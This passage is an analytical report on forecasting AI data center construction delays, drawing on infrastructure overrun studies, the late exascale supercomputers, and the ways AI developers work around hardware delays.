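| Coal, oil and gas power | 36% | 76% | 18% |
| Wind power | 22% | 64% | 12% |
| Roads | 20% | 71% | 15% |
| Electricity transmission | 8% | 12% | 8% |
| Solar power | 0% | 22% | 1% |

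A few very late projects raise some of these averages. Half of the dams overran their schedules by 27 percent or less, but the worst took five times as long as planned.

Large IT projects, such as new business software, have the most extreme overruns. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) found an average cost overrun of 27 percent among 1,471 projects. But one in six overran far more, by an average of 200 percent on cost and almost 70 percent on schedule.

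Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou attribute the pattern to modularity, which means building something large from many copies of a standard unit. They classify solar power, transmission, wind power and pipelines as "modular natives". These projects went 12 percent over budget on average, compared with 54 percent for everything else. About 8 percent of them ran at least 50 percent over budget, compared with 19 percent of the others.

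Flyvbjerg and colleagues also fitted a curve to the largest overruns. Among modular projects, overruns become about six times rarer each time the ratio of actual to estimated cost doubles. Among non-modular projects, they become only about half as common, which is too slow a decline for the distribution to have a finite average. In practice, the sample average keeps jumping as larger overruns turn up, so they describe the risk of non-modular projects as infinite.

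That conclusion probably does not apply to data center construction. IT projects make up more than half of the non-modular group, and Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2026) found in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* that IT was the only one of the 23 project types with such a heavy tail. Building a data center has little in common with an IT project such as replacing a company's accounting software. Heavy tails also matter less for a compute forecast than for a budget, because a site that never opens can't reduce the forecast by more than its planned capacity.

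The test of modularity also has a weakness, because the researchers classified the project types after ranking the data. The four types they called modular are the four with the lowest average overruns, so some difference between the groups was certain. Only one percentage point separates the modular type with the highest overrun, pipelines at 14 percent, from roads at 15 percent. The classification method can't explain a contrast as large as the one between solar farms and nuclear plants, but the data don't show where modular projects end and megaprojects begin.

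### Why repetition saves time

Builders learn from repetition. In the 1930s the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that each doubling of aircraft production cut the labor needed for one more aircraft by 20 percent. A crew putting up its fiftieth wind turbine has seen most of the problems that come up, while a crew building a one-off reactor faces many of its problems for the first time. As Flyvbjerg told Inside Climate News in *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*, "humans are actually very bad at getting things right the first time". Factories can also make standard parts while crews prepare the site, which shortens the project and leaves less time for strikes, new laws and other surprises.

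The other advantage is that an owner can use part of a modular project before the rest exists, whereas a nuclear reactor generates no power until it is finished. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) gives the example of Tesla's battery factory in Nevada, which the company designed as 21 blocks. Construction started in late 2014, and the first section was making products by the third quarter of 2015. When Tesla held the opening ceremony in July 2016, only three blocks were complete.

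Some projects have the predictable costs of modular construction but deliver nothing until they are complete. Crews build a pipeline from thousands of similar pieces, for example, but it can't deliver gas until they connect the last one. The same is true of a transmission line. If a data center depends on either, the average delay may be small, but any delay holds up all of the capacity behind the connection.

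### Which class data centers resemble

Much of a large data center is modular. Developers repeat the same hall or building many times, buy factory-assembled cooling and electrical equipment, and open the campus in stages, as at Abilene. McKinsey's *The capex crucible* describes standard designs as central to fast construction. Flyvbjerg lists server farms, along with wind and solar farms, among the things that owners can enlarge by adding units.

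The parts that connect a campus to the outside world are less repeatable, and building identical halls does not speed up permits or power connections. ThinkSet, a consultancy's magazine, compares the largest data centers to infrastructure projects because their substations, backup generators and other electrical systems can cost as much as everything else. *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, 2026), the white paper from Oxford and Marex, reports that builders can finish a data center in 18 to 24 months and then wait for a grid connection. In northern Virginia that wait can last seven years. Local opposition has slowed or stopped projects in Virginia and Ireland, and regulators halted new connections around Dublin from 2021 to 2025.

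This is compatible with Flyvbjerg's data, in which transmission projects are among the most punctual, because his measurements begin at the decision to build, after much of the wait for permits and a place in the grid queue. The 8 percent overrun therefore applies to a line that a utility has already approved. For an earlier project, a forecaster also has to estimate the time to approval and the chance that approval never comes.

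Learning also has limits. Experience stays with the people who did the earlier work, so a first-time developer benefits little from halls that other companies built. New chips can also make a proven design obsolete. According to Ansar and colleagues, an owner who built for air-cooled racks of 30 kilowatts in 2023 may need liquid-cooled racks of 100 kilowatts by 2026. The first hall for a new generation of chips is therefore partly a new design, even for a developer that has already built ten.

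### Overruns of data centers themselves

Atif Ansar, the lead author of the white paper, also co-founded Foresight Works, which sells scheduling software to data center builders. He told Fierce Network in *Optimism could kill the data center boom* that nine out of ten data centers are late and that the average delay is 34 percent. With that average delay, a two-year project would take about two years and eight months.

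By this measure, data centers overrun about as much as fossil-fuel power plants, which average 36 percent, and much more than wind farms. The comparison is rough because Foresight's data come partly from private equity firms that finance data centers, and because Ansar did not specify whether the 34 percent is measured against the plan at the time of the decision to build or a later one. He also gave only an average, which doesn't show how common very long delays are.

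nPlan's *The Data Center Delivery Problem* reports that 60 percent of data center projects slip by more than three months and that 88 percent face delays before the foundations are in place. That is a higher rate than the 40 percent that the Financial Times reported from SynMax's data for 2026. nPlan also sells software for preventing delays, and it doesn't state how many of the 750,000 schedules it has analyzed belong to data centers.

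Ansar and colleagues instead compare capacity added with capacity under construction. In 2024, the main North American markets gained about 1,750 megawatts (MW) of data center capacity, or 58 percent of the 3,000 MW under construction. This percentage is a poor measure of lateness because buildings that take 18 to 24 months to complete would not all have been due in the same year.

For now, adding 34 percent to the planned schedule is a reasonable starting point for a whole data center with approved power, but it can be badly wrong when the plan is unusual. Adding 34 percent to DataOne's four-month plan in New Jersey gives less than five and a half months, but the work took ten or eleven. When a plan is much shorter than normal, forecasters should instead use the actual durations of similar projects, such as SynMax's median of 18 months from land clearing to completion.

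Ansar argues that the main cause of delay is poor estimation, not power or supply chains, since builders know in advance how long a transformer takes to arrive. In his white paper, however, he calls grid connection perhaps the most acute bottleneck. Both can be true, because a long lead time delays a project only if the schedule allowed too little time for it.

### Splitting a campus into parts

Since a campus combines repeated buildings with one-off connections, a forecaster can give each part its own reference class. The opening date of each phase then depends on when the last part it needs is finished.

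Suppose a developer plans a campus of eight identical buildings. The first two will draw power from an existing grid line, and the other six need an on-site gas power plant. The developer plans to open the first phase 18 months after the decision to build and the full campus after 36 months. Both schedules include three months at the end of each phase to install and test the machines. The reference class for the buildings is wind farms, because there is no published record for repeated data halls.

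| Part | Planned time | Reference class | Average overrun | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two buildings | 15 months | Wind power | 22% | 18.3 months |
| Connection to existing line | 12 months | Transmission | 8% | 13.0 months |
| All eight buildings | 30 months | Wind power | 22% | 36.6 months |
| Gas power plant | 33 months | Coal, oil and gas power | 36% | 44.9 months |

The buildings determine when the first phase opens. With three months for installation, it opens after 21.3 months, about three months late. The gas plant determines when the project reaches full capacity, which happens after 47.9 months, about twelve months late.

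Applying Ansar's 34 percent to the whole 36-month plan would also give a delay of about twelve months. But a forecaster who pushed back every building's opening date by that much would predict the first two opening nearly nine months too late. This matters because a quarter of the campus may be enough to start a training run.

Epoch AI records the date a campus starts operating and the date it passes 1 gigawatt as separate milestones. It also warns that some companies call a campus "operational" from its first use of power, while others wait until a cluster is running.

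These estimates are slightly too early, because a phase is finished only when the slower of its parts is, and that is not always the part with the later average date. Suppose a building and its power connection each have an even chance of being on time or six months late, independently of each other. Each is three months late on average. Both are on time in only a quarter of cases, so the phase is four and a half months late on average. With eight such buildings, the last one is almost always six months late, even though the average delay per building is still three months.

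The design of the power supply can affect which reference class fits. A developer that installs many small generators can start some early and open more buildings before the rest arrive. One large plant is less flexible and may be riskier. Hurley describes a Boston University study of 662 energy projects, in which those above 1,561 MW had a significantly higher risk of cost overruns.

First phases can also be very late, because the first building often has to wait for work that serves the whole site. According to Index.vn, a Vietnamese news site, SynMax estimated that the first building at the Shackelford County campus in Texas, promised for late 2026, would be ready in December 2027 at the earliest if work continued at an average pace. If all the power comes from one new source, as at Oracle's New Mexico site, no building can open until that source is ready.

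The three months for installation may also be too short. The law firm Fenwick Elliott points out in *Delay Claims in Data Centre Construction* that contractors test the systems in sequence, often with shared equipment, and that one short-staffed company can delay the whole sequence. A forecaster should allow more time for the first hall with a new type of chip than for the fifth.

### Delays that many sites share

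Delays average out across many sites only if they have different causes. A shortage of gas turbines, or a fault in a new generation of chips, would delay many sites at once.

Suppose that 20 equally large sites are due next year and each has a 30 percent chance of being late. If the delays are independent, the chance that at least half are late is about 5 percent.

Now suppose there is a one-in-four chance of a turbine shortage. Each site has a 75 percent chance of being late if there is a shortage and a 15 percent chance if there isn't. The overall chance for each site is still 30 percent, so the expected number of late sites is still six. But the chance that at least half are late rises from 5 percent to about 25 percent.

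More sites hardly reduce this risk. The standard deviation of the average delay across *n* similar sites is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

where σ is the standard deviation for one site and ρ is the correlation between any two. When ρ is zero, going from 20 sites to 200 cuts the uncertainty in the share of late sites from 10 percentage points to 3. In the turbine example ρ is about 0.32, and the same change only cuts it from 27 points to 26.

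These probabilities are invented, but shared causes are common in data center construction. Ansar and colleagues describe shortages of transformers, switchgear, generators, cooling units and electricians, and note that one shortage can lead to another. When transformers are late, grid connections take longer, so developers turn to generators, which need their own permits. Other causes affect only some sites. A fault in an Nvidia chip would not directly delay a building designed for Google's TPUs, and a halt to new grid connections in Dublin does not affect sites in Texas.

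A forecaster can account for several shared causes of delay by first simulating whether events such as a turbine shortage occur, and then simulating the delay at each site given those events. In a severe shortage, it is better to start from the number of turbines manufacturers can deliver. A developer that pays more to get its turbines early takes them from another site, so its campus opens sooner but total capacity hardly changes.

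## Comparing with the late arrival of exascale supercomputers

Scientific supercomputers resemble AI data centers more closely than wind farms or power stations do, because they also depend on new chips. Around 2010, many forecasters expected a machine performing 10¹⁸ operations a second, or one exaflop, in about 2018. The first one in the public rankings appeared in mid-2022, about four years later than forecast. Late delivery accounts for only about one of those years.

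### Forecasts of an exaflop by 2018

The usual measure is the TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the 500 fastest supercomputers, ranked by how quickly they solve a large set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Between 1997 and 2008 the record rose from one teraflop (10¹² operations a second) to one petaflop (10¹⁵). In *Supercomputers* (2012), Meuer and Gietl fitted a trend to the first 39 lists. They found that the top machine's speed doubled every 13.2 months (1.88x a year) and expected an exaflop by 2019. Jack Dongarra, who helps compile the list, estimated about 2020, according to CIO (2012).

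*Future Trends in Computing* (Simon, 2010) gave the US Department of Energy's targets as 200 petaflops in 2015 and one exaflop in 2018, up from 2 petaflops in 2010. Reaching an exaflop by 2018 required growth of 2.2x a year. But the paper also reported that TOP500 machines were improving by 1.86x a year, a rate that reaches an exaflop only in 2020. The exaflop target was therefore about two years ahead of the trend, even before any project delays.

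Engineers already knew that power would be the main obstacle. In 2007 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked a group led by Peter Kogge how to build an exaflop machine by 2015 that would fit in 500 racks and use 20 megawatts (MW). Their 2008 study, which Richards and Campbell (2010) reprint in *Extreme Scale Computing Studies*, lists three further obstacles: too little memory, programs that might have to run a billion or more threads at once, and frequent hardware failures.

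At 10¹⁸ operations a second, every picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) of energy per operation adds one megawatt, so a 20 MW machine can spend 20 picojoules on each operation. Kogge (2011), in *The Tops in Flops*, expected the arithmetic itself to need only 5 to 10 picojoules within a decade, but moving data between chips, boards and racks would raise the total to at least 1,000 picojoules in a conventional design. The group's own from-scratch design still needed 67 MW. Kogge concluded that DARPA's machine was out of reach by 2015 and perhaps for the foreseeable future.

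Lucas, another member of the group, had been more optimistic, telling the Department of Energy in February 2008 that growth in raw computing power would "continue unabated".

The most accurate forecast came from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government. Its *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013) judged that an exaflop within 20 MW was likely to be feasible in six to ten years, or between 2019 and 2023. It advised the Department of Energy not to aim for a machine by 2020, partly because such a machine would have too little memory for many of the department's programs. *Exascale Computing Initiative Review* (2015), by ASCAC, the department's advisory committee on computing, endorsed an eight-year program and recommended treating the 20 MW limit as flexible. The expected date had moved into the early 2020s before anyone had ordered an exascale machine.

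### Aurora, Frontier and El Capitan

In April 2015 Argonne National Laboratory announced Aurora, a 180-petaflop machine due in 2018 that would use Intel's planned Knights Hill processor. Intel then had trouble with its 10-nanometer manufacturing process and canceled the processor. DatacenterDynamics reports that the companies extended the contract by three years and raised the target to one exaflop. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility promised delivery by the end of 2021, which would have made Aurora the first US exascale machine.

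The new design relied on a graphics processor from Intel, which did not yet compete with Nvidia and AMD in data center graphics chips. When Intel's next manufacturing process also had problems, the department confirmed that Frontier, a machine with AMD chips at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, would come first. Technicians finished installing Aurora's hardware in mid-2023. According to The Next Platform (2023), each graphics processor ran at 31.5 teraflops instead of the 52 that Intel had advertised, so Aurora had a peak speed of 2 exaflops instead of more than 3.3. Intel wrote off $300 million on a $500 million contract.

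The first three US exascale machines were all late. The promised dates for Frontier and El Capitan come from the discussion under The Next Platform's article, and *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026) gives the later listing dates.

| Machine | Main chips | Promised | On the TOP500 above one exaflop | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | AMD | 2021 | mid-2022 | 1 year |
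| Aurora | Intel | end of 2021 | by June 2024 | up to 2.5 years |
| El Capitan | AMD | late 2022 | November 2024 | 2 years |

These figures slightly overstate the delays, since a laboratory needs some months after delivery to assemble a machine and run the benchmark.

Aurora also shows that a delay can be much shorter when measured against the trend in compute. The hardware was in place four and a half years after the original date, but it was 11 times as fast as originally planned. At 1.88x a year, an elevenfold increase takes about 3.8 years, so the finished machine was only about eight months behind the old trend. Argonne still went more than four years without the 180 petaflops it had expected.

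Frontier may not have been the world's first exascale machine, because China apparently had two in operation by early 2022. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) confirms that China has several but no longer submits them to the list. Counting China's machines would move the milestone some months earlier, but not back to 2018. One Chinese machine did appear on the list in June 2026, when TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) announced that the previously unlisted system had overtaken El Capitan.

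### Slower growth across the whole list

While these projects were slipping, performance across the whole list was also growing more slowly. Erich Strohmaier, one of the list's founders, told Data Center Knowledge that it had grown about 80 percent a year until June 2013 and about 40 percent a year afterwards. A thousandfold increase takes about 11 years at the earlier rate and about 20 at the later one.

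The Register (2014) gives different growth rates, 90 percent a year from 1994 to 2008 and 55 percent a year after that. The two accounts seem to describe different parts of the list. Between November 2009 and June 2012, the speed of the 500th machine grew 54 percent a year, close to The Register's later figure, while the combined speed of all 500 grew 78 percent a year.

The Next Platform (2019) reports Strohmaier's explanation for this difference. Until about 2005 to 2007, engineers could make transistors smaller and run them faster without using more power. When this stopped working, the companies that own most of the smaller machines soon bought less performance, and growth at the bottom of the list slowed in 2008. Public laboratories, which own most of the largest machines, had steady budgets, so they saved for an extra year or two and then bought bigger systems. This kept the total growing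 until 2013. But they could not keep lengthening the wait, and the average age of a listed machine leveled off at just over 15 months, twice what it had been. *TOP500 Meanderings* (Feldman, 2017) adds that some laboratories had reached the power limits of their buildings.

We can test whether the trend shifted or slowed by extending the old growth rate and measuring the lag at several dates. The combined speed of the TOP500 list grew 1.84x a year from June 1993 to June 2012. The table compares that trend with later totals from Strohmaier's *TOP500 and Accidental Benchmarking* (2021) and from *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026*.

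| Date | Actual total (exaflops) | Old trend (exaflops) | Years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2012 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| June 2021 | 2.8 | 29 | 3.9 |
| June 2024 | 8.2 | 183 | 5.1 |
| November 2025 | 15.0 | 433 | 5.5 |

This is a slowdown rather than a shift, because the lag has kept growing instead of levelling off. The arrival of the exascale machines raised growth only slightly, to about 1.46x a year since June 2021. Even if unlisted Chinese machines had added 5 exaflops by November 2025, the lag would still be about five years.

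The record for the fastest machine follows the same pattern. Frontier reached an exaflop about three and a half years later than Meuer and Gietl's trend predicted. In June 2026, LineShine held the record with a 64-bit speed of about 2.2 exaflops, calculated from TOP500 (2026), which lists its speed in lower-precision arithmetic as 7.92 exaflops, 3.6 times its 64-bit speed. The trend would have reached 110 exaflops by then, so the record was more than six years behind. Anyone who had assumed after Frontier that the delay would stay at three and a half years would have predicted a machine several times faster than LineShine.

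### How much of the delay was project slip

The successive dates for the first exaflop show where the four years came from.

| Source of the date | First exaflop |
|---|---|
| Department of Energy target in 2010 | 2018 |
| TOP500 trend before the slowdown | 2019 or 2020 |
| Contracts for Frontier and Aurora | 2021 |
| First machine on the list | mid-2022 |

One or two years of the delay came from a target that was ahead of the trend, and another one or two from slower progress, which had already pushed the contract dates back to 2021. Only the last year came from the project running late. This split is approximate because the contract dates also reflect decisions about budgets and power. With more money and a 67 MW power limit, the department might have ordered a machine sooner.

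The 2015 contract for Aurora supports this reading. In its 2010 targets, the department had wanted 200 petaflops in 2015, but in the contract it ordered 180 petaflops for 2018. Plans were already three years behind those targets, although nothing in the contract was late yet. A forecaster who checked the contracts in 2015 could have ruled out a US exaflop in 2018 without estimating any construction delay.

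Project delays would have mattered much more if the department had relied on Intel alone. Aurora would then have been the first US exascale machine, and it didn't reach an exaflop until 2024. Because Oak Ridge had chosen a different supplier, the date of the milestone depended only on whichever project finished first. In the same way, a delay to one project has less effect on forecasts of the largest AI data center when several companies are competing to build it, unless they all need the same late chip.

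### How far the comparison applies to AI

The biggest difference is money. According to *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges*, planners in 2010 wanted an exascale machine for less than $200 million. Aurora cost $500 million, but even that is 1 percent of the building program that Anthropic announced in November 2025. AI companies have made up for slower progress in chips by quickly increasing their spending, which the laboratories could not do with steady budgets.

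This difference lasts only as long as spending keeps growing. Dean estimated that AI chips improve about 1.35x a year. If companies bought the same number of chips every year, the computing power they bought would grow at that rate, slightly slower than the TOP500 has grown since 2013. If AI spending stopped growing, the result could therefore be a slowdown like the one in supercomputing, even if every data center opened on time.

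AI developers also gained from lower precision, which the TOP500 ranking excludes. Strohmaier's slides include a second benchmark that permits it. By June 2021, Japan's Fugaku had reached 2 exaflops on that benchmark, compared with 0.44 in 64-bit arithmetic, and America's Summit had reached 1.15, compared with 0.15. By this measure, supercomputers reached an exaflop at least a year before Frontier. Nvidia's Selene, which uses A100 chips, ran 9.9 times as fast on this benchmark as in 64-bit arithmetic. AI chips have since moved to 8 bits and below, so few halvings of precision are left.

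Power also constrains AI data centers differently than it did exascale supercomputers. The 20 MW ceiling was chosen to limit running costs, and the 67 MW design that Kogge's group rejected would use about 5 percent of Colossus 2's power capacity. AI companies are willing to pay for far more electricity, but paying more only partly shortens the wait for it.

The late exascale supercomputers most resemble AI data centers in their dependence on new chips from one supplier. Argonne had designed Aurora around Intel's processors and could not easily switch when they were late. A delay to Nvidia's Rubin would put Hyperion and other sites in a similar position. Aurora's graphics processors also ran about 40 percent below their advertised speed, so a forecaster who corrected only the delivery date would still have overestimated the machine's speed.

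Delays of one to two and a half years are a reasonable bad case for an AI site that needs a supplier's first chip of a new kind. They are too long for a data center filled with chips that Nvidia already makes in large numbers, and three government machines are too few to give an average. Forecasters also should not apply exascale's four-year delay to AI, which would divide projected compute by 256 if compute grows 4x a year.

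The slowdown in the TOP500 can serve as a pessimistic scenario for long forecasts. Growth fell from 1.84x to 1.4x a year, a drop of about 45 percent on a logarithmic scale. The same proportional drop would reduce AI compute growth from 4x to about 2.1x a year. AI has different buyers and budgets, so this should not be the central estimate.

From 2008 to 2013, the largest supercomputers kept to their trend because laboratories were saving up for bigger machines, while growth across the rest of the list had already slowed. AI training compute has likewise grown faster than chip sales, partly for reasons that cannot last. A slowdown may therefore appear in chip sales and spending years before it appears in the largest training runs.

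## Accounting for how AI developers work around delays

When hardware is late, a developer can often still reach the same training compute on the same date. The delay reduces the amount of hardware running worldwide, but the developer can take a larger share of it, use more of that share for one training run, raise utilization or train for longer. If compute grows 4x a year, these changes must together increase the run's compute 4x to make up for a one-year delay, or 2x to make up for a six-month delay.

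The baseline may already include some of these increases in a developer's share of world compute. OpenAI's compute grew about 4x in 2025 while the world's grew about 3x, so a factor of about 1.3 came from OpenAI's rising share. A forecaster who extends the 4x trend already assumes that share will keep rising, so only a faster rise can make up for a delay.

### A larger share of the world's compute

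Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, depending on whether 16 million or 12 million H100-equivalents were running by then. The table applies both totals to the estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90 percent interval | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
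|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% | 51% |

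Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in an August 2026 interview that about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 was for OpenAI and Anthropic. If that is true worldwide and the world's stock of compute triples again, their combined share will rise from 18 to about 28 percent, an increase of about 1.5x. Since the baseline already includes a 1.3x increase, the extra gain offsets little more than a month of delay.

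If all five developers kept quadrupling their compute while the world's total compute tripled, they would be using all of it between spring 2028 and spring 2029. In practice they would reach the limit sooner, because other companies need chips too. Epoch AI calculates that 4x growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

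### Renting from clouds and rivals

Renting is the fastest way to gain share because the buildings already exist. Anthropic had planned for 10x growth in 2026, but in the first quarter its revenue and usage grew at an annual rate of 80x, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). In May it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 from SpaceX and expected the capacity within the month. Building a site of that size normally takes one to two years.

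Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has 276,000 H100-equivalents. If Anthropic's compute had been growing 4x a year since December, it would have reached about 2.1 million H100-equivalents by June, so renting Colossus 1 would have added 13 percent, or about one month's growth.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity* quotes Anthropic as saying that the new chips would serve its Claude Pro and Max subscribers, so they were not mainly for training either. The chips could still help training indirectly by letting Anthropic keep other chips on research.

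The rental added nothing to the world's stock of chips, and SpaceXAI gave up the equivalent of almost half the chips it was using at the end of 2025. The rental may also end early. PitchBook (2026) reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but that either side can leave with 90 days' notice. An emergency move would cost Anthropic an estimated $3 billion to $5 billion. A rival is most likely to want its chips back during a shortage, when the renter needs them most.

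Most rented compute comes from a few large companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so if they build late, renters have few alternatives. ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026) reports that Anthropic has signed contracts for 14.8 gigawatts over the coming years. That is about ten times the capacity it had at the end of 2025. But a contract for space in an unfinished data center does not protect the customer from construction delays. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* wanted to know how much of Anthropic's 2027 and 2028 capacity was under construction.

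### A larger fraction for training

Developers use most of their compute for work other than the final training of the models they release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The figures for two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12 and 23 percent. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

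In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users. If final training runs still took 10 percent of research compute, they used about 5 percent of the total. Their share of the operations performed was probably somewhat higher, since chips sit idle more often during experiments.

This reserve grew while developers expanded their data centers faster than their training runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. OpenAI's stock of compute grew about 17-fold in 2024 and 2025 alone.

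Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI expected in September 2025 that developers could keep training compute growing 5x a year for another one or two years by using a larger fraction of their compute stock for training. This could not continue much longer, because if a developer's stock grew 2.5x a year, the fraction would have to double every year. Starting from 10 percent, it would reach 40 percent after two years and 80 percent after three.

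Long before that, taking chips from experiments would slow the developer's search for better algorithms, and taking them from users would reduce the revenue that pays for the next data center. The developer also can't reassign some of the chips that run its models. Cloud companies run OpenAI's models for their own customers on compute that may equal another 25 percent of OpenAI's total, but Epoch AI notes that OpenAI doesn't control how they use it.

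### Longer training runs

Training runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020. If compute grows 4x a year, each year of this lengthening offsets about three months of delay. Lengthening has an economic limit because, when a run has to end on a fixed date, starting it earlier commits the developer to older chips and methods.

Epoch AI assumed that algorithms improve 3x a year and that chips deliver 1.35x more computing power per dollar. In a simple version of the argument, what a run of *L* years achieves is then proportional to

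*L* ÷ (3 × 1.35)^*L*

This is largest when *L* is 1/ln 4.05 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate (90 percent interval: 6.1 to 14.2 months). On the current trend, training runs reach 8.6 months in May 2027, though the interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029.

By the same trend, the longest runs now last about seven and a half months. Extending them to 8.6 months gives 1.15 times as much compute, enough to cover only about five weeks of delay.

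The best length for a training run depends on how fast algorithms and hardware improve. If algorithms improve 6x a year, the best length is only 5.7 months, and runs passed it in early 2026. A hardware delay makes the best length longer. When no better chips are coming, a developer that waits gains only better algorithms, and if those improve 3x a year, the best length is almost 11 months.

### Training across several sites

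If the building meant to hold all of a developer's chips is late, the developer can still use them together by splitting a training run between sites, though this adds no chips. New Carlisle, the largest site at the end of 2025, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic, which uses that site, had about 1.19 million in total, so a run across all its sites could have been at most 2.5 times as large as one at New Carlisle alone.

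The usual way to split training across sites is data parallelism. A model learns by repeatedly processing a batch of data, working out how to adjust its parameters and making the adjustment. Each site can hold a copy of the model and process part of every batch. The sites then combine their adjustments so the copies stay identical.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers a 10 GW training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 km of optical fiber. Processing each batch would take almost five seconds, and exchanging data between sites would take less than a quarter of a second. Even if the chips were idle during the exchange, training would take only 5 percent longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the buildings.

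Nobody has reported a run on that scale, but smaller ones exist. Google trained Gemini at multiple sites, according to Lockwood, and NVIDIA has described training a 340-billion-parameter model across data centers about 1,000 km apart.

The method has drawbacks. A larger network has more points of failure, and the developer needs permits to lay fiber across several states. Epoch AI expected companies to prefer a single campus if they could get enough power for it. A forecaster should therefore allow for this workaround when one large site is late, but not when chips are scarce everywhere.

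### Other chips, older chips and lower precision

Switching suppliers protects a developer against a late or faulty product, as Oak Ridge's choice of AMD protected the American exascale program from Intel's delays. Anthropic, which already used chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, agreed in July to buy up to 2 GW of AMD capacity (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD*, 2026). But these four suppliers compete for the same manufacturing capacity. Kandek's *Dylan Patel from SemiAnalysis at Dwarkesh* (2026) summarizes Patel's view that chip manufacturing, especially the supply of ASML's most advanced machines, is the long-run bottleneck. When chip plants are full, switching suppliers therefore adds little to the world's total compute.

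Companies can also keep old chips running longer, but this becomes valuable only after growth in compute slows. If the world's stock of compute triples every year, chips more than four years old make up at most 1/81 of it, or about 1 percent. If growth fell to 1.4x a year, the recent rate for supercomputers, they would make up about a quarter.

Owners have good reason to keep older chips, since hourly chip rental prices rose about 30 percent in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's lease on Colossus 1 runs until the oldest chips there are almost five years old.

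Training at lower numerical precision gives a one-time speedup. Denain and Wu count 8-bit arithmetic as about 1.5 times as fast as 16-bit, and on specification sheets it can be twice as fast. The switch would make up for roughly four to six months of delay for a developer that still trains in 16 bits, as Nesov suspects Anthropic does. A projection in H100-equivalents already uses 8-bit speeds, so adding this gain is justified only if the assumed utilization is low enough to reflect 16-bit training.

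### Power on the site

Gas turbines, engines or fuel cells let a data center open before its grid connection is ready. That can save years, because American utilities take more than 55 months to process requests above 200 megawatts, according to Epoch AI.

In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas generators, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*. The supplier, OnePWR, had ordered them from Caterpillar about two years earlier but needed money to complete the purchase. The generators cost $2 billion per gigawatt, about 4 percent of Huang's upper figure for a complete AI data center. They could supply more power than all of Anthropic's data centers had at the end of 2025.

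Anthropic avoided the wait by taking over another company's order, which not every developer can do. Generators also need gas and permits. xAI faces a lawsuit over its turbines in Memphis, and Oracle still needed a pipeline after switching to fuel cells in New Mexico. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data center with more than 1 GW of off-grid power.

Data centers can also get power sooner by cutting consumption at the right moments. Epoch AI cites a finding that the US grid could supply 76 GW to new data centers if they reduced their use for about 22 hours a year. They would lose at most 0.25% of their computing time. But neither reducing consumption nor using generators can help a site that is waiting for chips.

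### Better algorithms

All the workarounds so far raise training compute or protect it from a delay. Better algorithms instead let a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. They matter for forecasts of capability or effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms), but a forecaster should not count them as a workaround when forecasting training compute itself.

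GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many tasks. Epoch AI attributes this to new methods of post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text. These methods cut the initial training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still grew, from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion a year. The Claude models that Kaplan described in December 2026 also became more capable without larger training runs.

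*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The paper combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. It estimates the effect of compute alone from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a generation share a training method but differ in compute. Among these models, capability rose 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Frontier models gained another 0.297 points a year that extra compute couldn't explain. Matching one year of that gain with compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute.

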